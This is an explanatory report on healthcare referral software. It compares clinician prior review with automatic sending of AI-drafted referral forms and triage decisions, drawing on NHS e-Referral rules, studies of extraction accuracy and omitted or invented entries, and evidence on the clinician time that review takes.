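# Clinician review or automatic sending of AI referral outputs

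## The path of a referral and the points where a clinician can check it

A referral is a request from one care provider to another to take part in a patient's care. *Referrals and bookings*, a guide from England's National Health Service (NHS), calls the two sides the sender and the receiver. Typically, a general practitioner (GP) sends the referral and a hospital specialist receives it. US outpatient clinicians request more than 100 million specialist referrals a year, according to IHI/NPSF's *Closing the Loop* (2017), an expert panel's report on referral safety. In one study the panel cites, only half of referrals were completed.

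Software can now read a patient's record, recommend a referral, fill in the form, choose a clinic and send the request. A *referral output* is any recommendation, completed form or letter, or decision on urgency and destination that the software produces. A health service that adopts such software has to decide where, if anywhere, a clinician checks its outputs. *Prior review* means that a clinician reads and approves an output before it is sent or takes effect. *Automatic sending* means that the output is sent or takes effect without a clinician first approving that case. Other arrangements lie between these, and the risks of each depend on where along the referral's path the software acts.

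### One referral, step by step

Take an invented patient, a man of 62 in England who is tired and anaemic. His GP orders a stool test, which finds hidden blood, a possible sign of bowel cancer. The result enters his record as data. Software that reads the record recommends an urgent referral to a colorectal clinic and then completes the form with his name, medicines and recent blood results. This last operation is *pre-population*, and it is older than current AI: the IHI/NPSF panel was already recommending it to makers of record systems in 2017. Next comes authorisation. Either a clinician approves this referral, or the practice has decided in advance that referrals of this type may go without individual approval. (In the United States the same word often means an insurer's agreement to pay, which is a separate matter.)

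Sending a referral takes several steps. English practices and hospitals exchange referrals through the NHS e-Referral Service (e-RS), and the NHS's *Create referrals and bookings as a referrer*, written for software suppliers, lists the steps in order. The practice's software confirms the patient's identity against a national database, searches a directory for suitable services, and creates the referral with a shortlist of one or more services. It then uploads the letter and attaches it to the referral. The recommended limit for adding the letter is one working day for urgent and suspected-cancer referrals and three working days for routine ones. A practice could therefore create the referral immediately and hold the letter back for a clinician to read, but for our patient it would have one working day at most.

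From there the referral can go to a triage service, where the hospital assesses it before offering anything, or the practice can book an appointment directly if the clinic allows it. If the clinic has no free slots, the software can pass the booking to the hospital, which adds the patient to a worklist. For this report, the path ends when the patient sees the specialist.

A clinician might catch a mistake at the recommendation, on the completed form, at triage, or in the consulting room, but some of these points are better for checking than others. The GP can compare the form with the record and with what the patient said. The triaging specialist probably knows better which patients need the clinic, but depends heavily on the information the sender supplied, and a letter that omits a blood-thinning drug may not look incomplete. If the mistake is found only at the appointment, the patient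 has already waited. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, argues more generally that human oversight is most meaningful before a high-consequence or irreversible action and least meaningful as a nominal final check.

### Outgoing and incoming referrals

"Automatic" means different things at the GP practice and at the hospital. At the practice, it means that the software sends a new request, possibly for a patient whom no clinician had thought of referring. At the hospital, the request already exists, usually because a clinician wanted it, and the software accepts, rejects, ranks or redirects the referral before any specialist has read it. NHS Lothian's triage system, in Scotland, handles incoming referrals.

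In *Stage 1.3*, an NHS guide to the e-RS software connections, the receiving hospital opens a worklist, retrieves the attachments and clinical information, and then accepts the referral, rejects it or records a triage outcome. The IHI/NPSF panel wanted specialists to ask at this point whether the referral is necessary, pass it to a different specialist where that makes sense, and request tests before the visit. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, advises receiving practices to tell the sender what happened to each request, including when it was not appropriate or they could not schedule it.

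England's technical rules let a hospital use software to accept a referral by rule with nobody logged in, but they don't let a GP practice use software to create one this way. Creating a referral requires a logged-in health worker, according to the NHS's *e-Referral Service* entry in the government's catalogue of software interfaces. The entry describes *unattended access*, in which software acts with no authenticated person present, as read-only. In April 2025, the NHS's *Using automation to improve the triage and referral management pathway* announced one exception, which lets software on the receiving side record a triage outcome unattended. Its example is a service that automatically accepts a referral when the patient meets fixed criteria on age, sex, area, blood pressure, obesity and smoking. A companion page, the NHS's *End User Organisation responsibilities for accessing the e-Referral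 Service*, limits unattended write access to administrative actions that involve no clinical decision.

The NHS notes in its description of who uses the service that administrative staff may create referrals on behalf of clinicians. The login requirement therefore doesn't mean that a clinician must review a referral before it is sent.

The interface in *Create Outbound Referral*, from the GP record software supplier Medicus, has a separate field for the clinician who decided to refer, used when someone else's account creates the referral. A login shows only that someone was present, so it can't confirm that a clinician read the form.

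### Five arrangements

The table sets out the choices for an outgoing referral. For an incoming one, read "accepts, rejects or ranks" in place of "sends".

| Arrangement | What the software does | What the clinician does, and when | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | Recommends a referral | Decides, then completes and sends the form | No referral goes |
| Pre-populated form awaiting approval | Completes the form and holds it | Reads, corrects and approves it before it goes | The form waits, unsent |
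| Opt-out sending | Completes the form, alerts the clinician, sends after a set time | Can stop it before the time runs out | The referral goes |
| Automatic sending with review afterwards | Sends at once | Checks all or a sample of referrals after they take effect | The referral stands, errors included |
| Automatic sending without routine review | Sends at once | Looks only when a complaint or failure prompts it | The referral stands, errors included |

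The last column matters because a form awaiting approval and a form under opt-out sending can look identical on the screen, with the same text and buttons. But if the GP is away for a week, our patient goes unreferred when the form needs approval, and goes to the clinic on an unread form under opt-out sending. The IHI/NPSF panel recommended alerts for referral orders that a practice has not completed in time, which deals with the first problem. Under opt-out sending, a lack of response doesn't show whether the clinician read the form and agreed or never opened it. A trial of palliative care referrals used this opt-out arrangement.

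The American Medical Association (AMA) makes similar distinctions in its taxonomy for the codes that US doctors use to report their services. *CPT Appendix S*, which an editorial panel revised in May 2026, divides autonomous software into three levels. At Level I, a clinician must implement or reject the recommendation, as with suggestions and forms awaiting approval. Level II software must give clinicians a reasonable opportunity to negate the action before it happens, as opt-out sending does. Level III software starts the action itself, and the action continues unless a clinician intervenes. The AMA still expects clinicians to oversee and review the performance of Level III software, so this level fits automatic sending with review afterwards. No level covers automatic sending without routine review. This gap may suggest that the AMA expects some review, but it does not prohibit the practice,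 since the taxonomy exists to describe services for reporting and payment.

Clinician review may not work as its name implies. If a GP approves forty forms without opening them, the referrals are in effect sent automatically, after a delay. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) ranks software agents by the role left to the user. At the level where the user is an "approver", it lists preventing disengagement and "meaningless approvals" as an unsolved design problem. Health researchers call a related problem *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* warns that decision support, meant as an extra defence against error, can end up replacing the clinician's own vigilance. That evidence is indirect, since it comes from prescribing rather than referrals.

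A service can use different arrangements for different patients. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) propose sending some cases to the AI alone, some to a clinician alone and some to both. They object to having a human in every decision because it takes up scarce clinician time and there is little evidence that it improves overall performance. Their criteria for dividing the cases include the clinical context, the stakes of the decision, the software's confidence, and the known weaknesses of both software and humans. Confidence alone is not enough, because the software may be confident about an output that is too important to leave unread. For referrals, cases are divided by *automation criteria*, the conditions a case must meet before the software may act without prior review.

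Jia and colleagues use the reading of bowel biopsies as their worked example, which does not carry over easily to referrals. They think tasks that depend less on context are better suited to delegation. A GP's referral often depends on symptoms, history and what the patient wants, so by their criterion it seems harder to delegate than reading a biopsy. Delegation seems easier for incoming referrals that a service accepts on age and blood pressure.

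### Four kinds of error

The patient with the positive stool test can illustrate all four.

- A *missed referral* is a patient who needed a referral and for whom none was made. Suppose his result arrives as a scanned letter that the software cannot read, and nobody else acts on it.
- An unnecessary referral sends a patient who does not need to go. Perhaps he had the relevant examination last month at another hospital, and the software did not find the report.
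- Wrong content means that the right referral carries false or missing information, such as a medicine list without the blood thinner he takes.
- Wrong urgency or destination means that the request goes at the wrong speed or to the wrong place, for instance as a routine request to a general stomach clinic.

A *consequential error* is one that could change the patient's care, such as a wrong telephone number, which may cause the patient to miss the appointment. A misspelt street name may be harmless.

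Prior review can in principle find the last three kinds, since each leaves a document that a clinician can compare with the record. It cannot find a missed referral, such as that of the man with the scanned letter, because the software has generated nothing to review. Finding him requires a different check, such as searching for abnormal results with no matching referral or reading a sample of records for which the software recommended nothing. The IHI/NPSF panel's analysis also excludes patients whom nobody considered referring, because it begins once a clinician has decided to refer. It does include intended orders that are never created.

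If a hospital's software wrongly rejects an incoming referral for our patient, the effect on him may be much the same as if no one had referred him, but the rejected request remains on file, where a reviewer can find it. A hospital that reviews only the referrals its software accepts would miss this error.

### What review buys and what it costs

Prior review delays referrals and takes clinician time on every output, including correct ones, but it stops some errors. The *catch rate* is the share of consequential errors that reviewers notice and correct. Automatic sending avoids the delay and saves clinician time, but it lets all the software's errors through. The *residual error rate* is the share of referrals that still contain a consequential error when they take effect.

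In a hypothetical example, software produces 1,000 referrals, 40 of which contain a consequential error, and reviewers catch half of those. Review before sending leaves 20 faulty referrals, a residual error rate of 2%, while automatic sending leaves all 40, or 4%. Clinicians therefore read 50 referrals for each one they correct. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the errors would have done to the patients. Neither rate includes patients who should have been referred but weren't, because both count only the referrals the software produced. A service could therefore report a very low residual error rate while overlooking many people who needed to be seen.

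Delay can also harm patients, particularly where the GP suspects cancer. The official waiting time can omit delay that occurs before the referral is created, because e-RS sets the start date itself by default. The NHS allows software to supply an earlier date where steps such as reviews came first, if the national elective care team has approved the method.

*Review after sending*, in which a clinician checks all or a sample of outputs once they have taken effect, removes the delay but keeps some of the labour. The sooner the review happens, the more it can repair. The NHS connections let a referrer change the shortlist or cancel an appointment or the whole referral, so a practice that finds our patient's request in the routine queue after two days can still move him. If the practice finds it after two months, it can correct the record, but he will already have spent those months in the wrong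 queue.

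## How software fills in a referral, and the errors it makes

Software fills in a referral form in five steps. It selects the parts of the patient's record that may matter, extracts facts from them, maps each fact to a field on the form, checks the format of every entry, and shows the draft to a clinician. Under automatic sending, the software sends the form instead of showing it to a clinician. Most errors occur in the first three steps, and the format check finds only some of them.

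The 62-year-old man with anaemia and hidden blood in his stool may have thirty years of consultations, test results and hospital letters on file. If the software does not select the letter recording a hospital's change to one of his medicines, no later step can restore that fact. Much of the worry about *language models*, programs trained on large amounts of text to read and write it, concerns *hallucination*, the invention of facts with no basis in the source. Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, argue that the discussion should shift to the facts that clinical software fails to retrieve.

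Extraction turns a phrase such as "down 6 kg since Christmas" into the fact that the patient has lost weight. Mapping finds where that fact belongs on each clinic's form. One form may have a tick box for weight loss, another may ask for the number of kilograms, and a third may have only a blank space for the history.

*Ref.AI* (2026) describes a prototype from Singapore that follows much the same sequence. After one click, a language model extracts the reason for referral, history, medicines and diagnoses from the clinical notes. The software checks the result against the form's *schema*, a formal description of the fields and what each one accepts, and then fills in the form for the clinician to review and submit. The developers showed drafts to two GPs and one clinician who makes long-term care referrals. The GPs thought the simpler drafts needed no editing. For complex cases, one GP estimated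 five minutes or less of editing, compared with 7–10 minutes to complete a form by hand. The third clinician rated the drafts 4 out of 5 for accuracy. The developers don't report a count of errors, and they list the project as not active.

### Copying coded data or reading free text

Software can fill in a form without a language model. HL7, which sets standards for exchanging health data, describes this older method in *Form Population*. The form's designer specifies where each answer should come from, and the software queries the record for it. This suits facts that the record already holds as separate coded items, such as a date of birth or the latest haemoglobin result. The same record always produces the same form, and someone can trace a wrong entry to the form's rules or to the record.

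But a rule of this kind also copies any mistakes in the record. *Medication Error Rate in Transition of Care* (Prior, Cheek and colleagues, 2019) compared the medicine lists in computer-generated GP referrals to a Tasmanian emergency department with the histories that hospital pharmacists took from the same patients. Of 143 patients, 135 had at least one discrepancy. The most common kind, 40% of all discrepancies, was a medicine that should not have been on the list. One referral named five medicines, none of which the patient was taking, and left out a blood thinner and a steroid that the patient did take. All these patients were ill enough to be admitted, so their lists may have been longer and messier than most. Still, *Medication errors in primary health care records* found that only 16% of the lists it examined in Swedish primary care matched what patients took.

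Rules also can't use a symptom that the GP typed into a sentence. A language model can, but it introduces some new errors. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), the best model correctly answered 95.3% of 1,664 questions about patients' records and got 78 wrong. The researchers also asked each question in a second wording with the same meaning. In 38 cases, one wording produced a correct answer and the other an incorrect one. A small change to a form's wording could therefore change what the software enters on it, even if the patient's record stays the same.

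A service can combine the two methods, using rules for the coded fields and a model for the free text. Reviewers would then need to know which method filled each field, because the two are likely to make different errors.

### What a format check lets through

A form's schema can require haemoglobin to be a number with a unit from an approved list, and weight loss to be "yes" or "no", but an entry can meet these requirements and still be false. Ref.AI's developers say that they validate the output against the schema to ensure correctness, but this validation can't ensure that the entries are true.

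*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between valid format and correct values on general material, mostly encyclopaedia passages, with some documents and meeting transcripts. GPT-5.4, the highest-ranked of the 21 models tested, produced output that satisfied the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its individual values were right. The scoring was strict, so a model that wrote "United States" where the answer key had "American" got no credit. The researchers had also switched off the model's reasoning mode. The 79.8% figure is therefore a poor guide to how a current model would do on a referral form, but the gap between the two figures shows that a valid format is weak evidence that the values are right.

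*When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about software that places orders. One of the larger models produced orders with the right meaning 81.3% of the time with a schema and 83.0% without one, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers advise developers not to let schema-valid output trigger a transaction directly, and to add a second check that applies knowledge of the subject. For a referral, that check might hold back any form with a haemoglobin level no living patient could have.

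### One form with four errors

Suppose the software has drafted our patient's referral, using rules for his medicines and a language model for the rest. The draft contains four errors, all invented for illustration.

| Field | In the record | On the draft | What a reader needs to spot it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Coded list: warfarin. Later hospital letter: warfarin stopped, apixaban started | Warfarin | The hospital letter, or the patient |
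| Haemoglobin | 98 g/L | 98 g/dL | The form alone |
| Weight loss | GP's note: "down 6 kg since Christmas" | No | The GP's note |
| Family history | Nothing | No family history of bowel cancer | The whole record |

All four entries pass the format check. Only the haemoglobin looks wrong on the page, since 98 g/dL is more than five times a healthy man's level. A busy reviewer may miss even that error, because noticing it requires looking at the unit.

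Even a careful GP who checks the form against the coded medicine list could miss the warfarin error, because the two match and are both out of date. The clinic may then plan the patient's colonoscopy around a blood thinner he no longer takes.

The entry for weight loss hides a *red flag*, a symptom that raises suspicion of serious disease. The model missed the GP's phrase and entered "No", which reads as though somebody had asked about weight loss. If the form allowed "not recorded" as a third answer, and the software used it whenever it found nothing, the reader would at least have a reason to ask.

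The software invented the family history, but to confirm this the reader must search thirty years of notes and find no record of one. Linking each entry to its source passage would shorten the search, because an invented entry would either have no link or link to a passage that did not support it.

### Accuracy on referrals

Two studies report how accurately software reads incoming referrals. In both, the software reads a form or letter instead of a full record, so it has much less to search.

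*RAPTOR* (Abioye, Ashraf and colleagues), a paper from the 2025 MICCAI conference on medical imaging, tested automated data extraction on 111 synthetic referrals for suspected bowel cancer. Clinicians had designed the referrals to include typed text, handwriting, tick boxes and overwritten values. One program converted each document's image into text, and a language model then extracted 42 fields. The researchers compared the results with the clinicians' own extraction. Average accuracy was 94.83% for GPT-4o-mini and 93.72% for DeepSeek-R1.

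The average gives the GP's fax number the same weight as the patient's symptoms. GPT-4o-mini extracted the fax number correctly every time, but it was right about iron deficiency anaemia on only 59% of referrals, about weight loss on 78% and about haemoglobin on 82%. Its average over the seven symptom fields alone is about 87%, and DeepSeek-R1's is about 80%. The researchers list causes including misread tick boxes, a handwritten "Y" taken for an "N", and confusion over the units of the stool test. Their test set included a haemoglobin of 119.0 g/dL, the same mistake as in our invented form. A bowel clinic uses the symptom fields to decide how urgently to see someone, so 94.83% overstates how well the software handles the most important part of the referral.

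The system also attached a confidence score to each field, so that a clinician could check the doubtful ones. GPT-4o-mini's average confidence on iron deficiency anaemia was about 60%, very close to its accuracy. From that average, a service could tell that the field was unreliable, but not which 45 of the 111 entries were wrong. DeepSeek-R1's confidence was higher than its accuracy on some fields, such as haemoglobin, where it was 76% confident and 68% accurate. The researchers used January 2025 versions of both models without special training, and newer models may do better. Real referrals may also be messier than invented ones.

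The second study tested Bloom, software that extracts data from incoming referrals and sorts them using rules that clinicians have defined. *Automating referral intake and triage*, a 2026 conference abstract by Tahir, Gollapalli and Salman, covered 200 referrals to a breast clinic in Dublin, of which 15 were excluded. The researchers counted Bloom's decision as correct if it agreed with the clinic's staff, and a blinded consultant review resolved any disagreements. Bloom reached 95.9% accuracy and identified every urgent case.

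This design can hide errors, because if Bloom and the staff had both marked an urgent referral as "soon", no consultant would have looked at it and the study would have counted it as correct. But Bloom also moved 17 referrals from "soon" to "urgent", and 95.9% accuracy means it made only about eight errors. The consultants must have upheld about half of those upgrades or more, which means the staff had ranked those patients too low.

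The 95.9% figure describes the triage decision and is little evidence of whether the data behind that decision were correct. Tahir and colleagues report separately that extraction "succeeded" for 98.4% of referrals, but they do not define success, so that figure might include referrals from which Bloom extracted a wrong value.

### Omissions and inventions in AI-written letters

Few studies count the errors in AI-written referral letters. The most relevant one, *Completeness and Quality of Neurology Referral Letters* (Rattananan, 2025), tested GPT-4o on five invented cases, requesting ten letters for each with the same instructions every time. The letters were fluent, scoring an average of 91.6% for language, but 36 of the 50 had gaps in their content. Many left out negative findings, for instance that a patient with memory problems was still properly oriented. GPT-4o received the complete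 case every time, so a poor record can't explain the gaps.

The author, a doctor, scored all 50 letters alone and had no letters by human doctors for comparison. His scoring scheme covers completeness, language and structure but does not count invented facts. The evidence on invented facts is indirect and comes from other kinds of document.

*AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) examined 135 letters of the kind that US clinicians send to insurers for approval of a treatment. The researchers found no invented medicines, clinical values or trials, but they had given the model every relevant fact, and they expect more errors when the record is incomplete. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* gives some indirect support for that expectation. Reviewers found 15 instances in which the model had filled in a passage that was blacked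 out in the original note, in one case with "headache". A model may fill in an empty field on a referral form in the same way.

*AI scribes*, which draft notes from a recorded consultation, provide more indirect evidence. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, ran seven products on eight simulated GP consultations. One product recorded a non-smoker as a pipe smoker. Omissions made up 83.8% of the errors and hallucinations 7.8%. Doctors rated 18.8% of the hallucinations and 5.3% of the omissions as severe. Because omissions were so much more common, they still accounted for 60% of severe errors.

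The balance between omissions and wrong entries may change when the software fills defined fields instead of writing a summary. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that could also see the medicine packets made errors in 46 of 2,160 data points, of which 36 were wrong entries and 10 were omissions. The wrong entries included nine dates of birth and a prawn allergy recorded as no known allergy. This evidence is also indirect, but a medication history resembles a referral form more than a consultation note does.

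Doctors' own referrals are not a high standard to beat. *Quality of Referral Letters Written by Family Physicians to Otologists* judged that 74% of 1,000 letters to ear specialists contained too little information for a proper decision. Doctors also write things that nobody said. In a small simulation, *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation* (Foo, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found GPs' notes that mentioned a high body mass index when the consultation had covered only weight. The GPs had seen the patient, though, so this inference seems less worrying than an invented detail. *Quality, readability, and information fidelity*, which is also indirect evidence because it compared consent documents, found hallucinations in 19 of 70 AI-written texts and in none of the physicians' texts. The physicians left things out more often, in 14 texts against 6, although that difference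 could be due to chance. Replacing doctors' letters with AI drafts may therefore reduce omissions but add invented details, and a total error count would not show this change.

### Accuracy per field and accuracy per form

Suppliers often quote accuracy per field, but a clinic receives whole forms. If a form has *n* fields and the software fills each correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that the whole form is correct is *pⁿ*. With 20 fields at 99%, that is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so about 18% of forms contain at least one error. At 95% per field, the share with an error rises to 64%. To bring that share down to 1%, the software would need to fill each field correctly 99.95% of the time.

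Errors are rarely independent. A bad scan can spoil several fields at once, so the same number of errors falls on fewer forms. At 99% accuracy, forms with 20 fields average one error for every five forms. The share of forms with an error could range from 1%, if every field on those forms were wrong, to 20%, if no form had more than one error. The figure of 18%, which assumes independent errors, is near the top of that range.

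The MICCAI study reports accuracy for individual fields but not for whole forms. GPT-4o-mini was 94.83% accurate across 42 fields, an average of about 2.2 errors per referral. It was wrong about iron deficiency anaemia on 41% of referrals, so at least 41% contained an error. If errors in different fields were independent, about 91% would contain one. Singh and colleagues measured accuracy at both levels and found that GPT-5.4 got 79.8% of values right but only 46.9% of responses entirely right.

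Not all of these errors are consequential. Before choosing an arrangement, a service needs to know what share of forms contain at least one consequential error, which it can't work out from the average error rate across all fields.

### Structured referral forms

Another approach is to change what the GP sends, so that software has less to interpret. *An approach to make general practitioner referrals suitable for artificial intelligence deployment* (Lesiawan, Sutherland and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for heart referrals in New Zealand's Waitematā district, where GPs mostly write free text. The structured form would use tick boxes, leave some room for comments, and require a *minimum dataset*, the facts the specialist needs for every patient with a given complaint. For chest pain, these include whether exertion brings the pain on and whether the patient is also short of breath.

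The proposal responds to a gap in GPs' knowledge. The researchers surveyed 24 GPs, and only 29% felt confident that they knew what information cardiology required. The sample was small and consisted of GPs who had happened to telephone the cardiologists. The researchers also reviewed 3,145 declined referrals and found that the hospital had asked for more information in 8% of them.

A required question about weight loss would make it harder for our patient's GP to forget the symptom, but pre-population software could still fill in "No" for the GP. Structured data can also be wrong from the start. The hospital's clerical codes showed 3,505 declined referrals, about a tenth more than the researchers could confirm from the patients' records.

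The main drawback is the extra time referrers need. The district's orthopaedic service already uses a structured form, and GPs told the researchers informally that they book a separate appointment just to complete it. The form does show at once whether the patient qualifies for a joint replacement and with what priority, so the GP can discuss the result with the patient during the appointment. Lesiawan and colleagues acknowledge that a form can include only a limited number of questions before it takes too long. They suggest that AI scribes could help gather the answers, which would bring the scribes' omissions and inventions into the form. They had too little information for a cost–benefit analysis, so nobody yet knows whether the hospital would save more time than the extra appointments take from GPs and their patients.

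## How much clinician time review takes

Gastroenterology consultants at the Western General Hospital in Edinburgh triage 30 to 40 referrals a day, according to NHS England's *Using intelligent automation to improve the triage and referral management pathway*. An experienced clinician could take 4 to 5 minutes over each one, so a day's referrals could take 2 to 3.3 hours. NHS Lothian, the health board that runs the hospital, receives 16,000 new gastroenterology referrals a year, which would take roughly 1,070 to 1,330 hours to triage at that rate. A consultant who works 40 hours a week for 42 weeks a year works 1,680 hours. The annual referral figure is higher than the daily one implies, presumably because the daily one covers only one of the board's hospitals.

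Each minute added to the average would add 267 hours a year to the board's clinician time, so it matters whether 4 to 5 minutes is right. NHS England doesn't explain where the figure came from. The board developed its triage software with the consultancy Deloitte, which had a commercial interest in comparing the minutes a clinician takes with the seconds the software takes.

The figure also measures the time a clinician needs to read a referral and decide what to do with it, not the time needed to check a decision that software has already proposed. Checking may be quicker when the proposal is obviously right, but slower when the reviewer disagrees, because she has to read the letter, make her own decision and then consider why the software proposed a different one. Disagreement could be common in Lothian, where triage had more than 120 possible outcomes and clinicians varied considerably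 in how they decided.

The closest figure for outgoing referrals is one GP's untimed estimate that editing a complex Ref.AI draft would take five minutes or less. Most of the timed evidence is indirect because it concerns other AI-drafted documents, mainly replies to patients' messages and consultation notes.

### Logs, observers and questionnaires

Researchers usually measure review time from the record system's log, which records the time of each click. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) used such a log in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* to measure read time and reply time separately. Read time ran from when the doctor last selected the message to the click that started a reply, and reply time ran from that click until the doctor sent the reply.

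Logs can cover thousands of messages with little effort, but they don't show what the clinician was doing between clicks. If a GP takes a phone call with a draft open, the call counts as review time. If she opens a draft, leaves it to check an old hospital letter and then selects it again, the timing restarts under the definition above, and her first reading is not counted. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, tried to remove interruptions by excluding messages that clinicians read for more than 10 minutes or spent more than 6 minutes answering. Each cut-off removed about 4% of messages. Some of those may have been difficult messages that required a long search of the record. A similar cut-off in a study of referrals could exclude much of the time spent checking.

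An observer with a stopwatch can time phone calls and searches. *Ambient scribe in general practice* calls continuous outside observation the gold standard for measuring time. It found that GPs who used an AI scribe spent 42.7 seconds less on documentation per consultation, but their consultations were no shorter. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, which used observers in Singapore, found 0.8 minutes less documentation and no change in consultation length. Measuring only documentation would not have shown that consultations were no shorter. Observation is expensive, though, so samples tend to be small, and clinicians may check more carefully while someone is watching.

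The measured time also depends on which hours a study covers. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, doctors spent an average of 173 seconds per patient on documentation with a scribe and 254 seconds without one. These times cover only work during the shift, not any notes the doctors finished afterwards.

Questionnaires are the cheapest method, and they let clinicians report effort, which logs don't record. But the answers depend on clinicians' memories and impressions of how long review took, which can differ from the measured time.

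All three methods can miss the time a draft spends waiting to be read. NHS England reports an estimate that automating triage for urgent suspected cancer would shorten the path from referral to treatment by about one to three days. Reading the referral accounts for perhaps five minutes of that, and most of the rest is presumably waiting. Studies of doctors' time also miss checks by other staff. If a practice nurse confirms the medicine list before the GP opens the form, the GP's review looks quick because the nurse's time isn't counted.

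### Time spent on AI-drafted replies

The study by Tai-Seale and colleagues took place in San Diego in 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers randomly assigned 52 volunteer doctors to receive AI drafts either immediately or three weeks later, and also compared them with 70 colleagues who had not volunteered. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts increased read time by 21.8%. Reply time fell by 5.9%, which could be due to chance, and replies became 17.9% longer. The changes in time were small. Doctors in the first group had typically spent 26 seconds reading and 70 seconds replying, so the drafts added about 6 seconds of reading and saved about 4 seconds of replying.

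A draft can take time to read but save little writing. In one example from the study, a patient wrote about knee and elbow pain, and the software drafted a 103-word reply that raised the possibility of an X-ray. The doctor kept only the first sentence and sent a 59-word reply that advised an examination first.

Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues found a similar trade-off at a Dutch university hospital in 2024. Over 16 weeks, 100 clinicians answered 919 messages, choosing each time whether to start from the AI draft or a blank page. The table gives median times, so the first two columns of seconds do not add up to the third.

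| How the clinician replied | Messages | Reading before starting | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank page | 390 | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s |
| Draft, at least 10% of wording matched | 227 | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s |
| Draft, less than 10% of wording matched | 302 | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s |

Clinicians who made real use of the draft wrote faster than those who started from a blank page, but they took longer to begin. The four-second difference in total time could easily be due to chance. Clinicians who started from a draft replaced nearly all of it more than half the time, and those replies took the longest. Because clinicians chose when to use a draft, the three groups of messages may have differed in difficulty. Both this study and the one in San Diego used GPT-4. A current model's drafts might need less correction, but clinicians would still have to read them.

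Reading drafts that go unused can also take time. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* followed 75 health workers in New York from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts. Turnaround was 6.76% faster with drafts, or about 20 seconds per message according to NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. But the software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that staff never answered, and the researchers couldn't be certain whether staff read the drafts they didn't use. TechTarget reports the researchers' estimate that reviewing a draft adds 135% to the time spent on a message. If staff often read drafts and then ignored them, that extra time would more than cancel the saving.

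Later reviews have not found consistent time savings. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, most of which used simulated or de-identified messages. In the live pilots, clinicians edited nearly every draft they used, and measured time savings were inconsistent. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes a live pilot in which clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

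### Fewer edits and less time

In July 2026, Dartmouth researchers presented *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), which tested drafts on 700 cases, 100 of them partly synthetic. Press reports described the study as an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinicians, but that is the size of the whole data pool, and the researchers set aside 144,000 of those conversations for training models.

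The researchers compared each draft with a clinician's reply to the same message. *Precision* is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and *recall* is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. A standard score combines the two, *F*₁ = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The best commercial model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a precision of 20% and a recall of 43% on the partly synthetic cases, so a clinician would have had to delete about four-fifths of a typical draft and add more than half of the reply. The average *F*₁ score was 0.26, which the researchers interpret as an expected 26% reduction in editing.

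Clinicians' different habits may cause much of the mismatch. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician, the score was only 0.24. Referral forms leave less room for personal style than messages do, so drafts of them might match better.

Even so, 26% less editing does not mean 26% less time, because the score counts deleting a sentence and writing one as equal work and leaves out reading. A draft that needed no edits would count as a 100% reduction, but the clinician would still have to check it. The researchers did not measure clinicians' time but plan to study it next, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026).

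The team so far has only an impression of how much time AI drafts save. Timothy Burdick, a family doctor on the team, told the university that physicians he works with think drafts save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), he guesses that drafts will bring a substantial benefit once doctors edit less than 30% of the content.

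### Time spent on AI-drafted notes

Studies of AI scribes rarely time the editing separately. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that clinicians in simulations took a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note, and that the time varied between products. This is close to the triage time in Lothian, but the tasks are too different for either figure to support the other.

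An average review time can also leave out the worst cases. In a small palliative care pilot, *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, two trainee doctors used a scribe for 19 notes that the researchers could grade. Two needed more than an hour of editing, so the doctors gave up, and the researchers left both out of the timing comparison. Even at 60 minutes each, those two notes would have contributed 6.3 minutes to the average across all 19. They were each doctor's first successful attempt, so practice might have prevented some of the editing. A service that measures its review time should still count the forms that clinicians abandon.

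Larger studies measure the net time saved, after subtracting the time clinicians spend checking the software's output. A *JAMA* study used records from 8,581 US clinicians, 1,809 of whom used AI scribes. MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the ‘modest savings’ chapter* reports that scribe users spent about 16 minutes less on documentation per eight-hour shift, and 13.4 minutes less in the record system overall. These were reductions of 10% and 3%, according to RheumNow (2026).

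O'Kane and colleagues warn that measures such as the time a clinician spends in the note may overstate the benefit. Many scribes require the clinician to copy the text into the record, so a log may miss edits made before pasting. O'Kane and colleagues also found that time savings were more consistently favourable in studies whose authors declared financial ties to the product.

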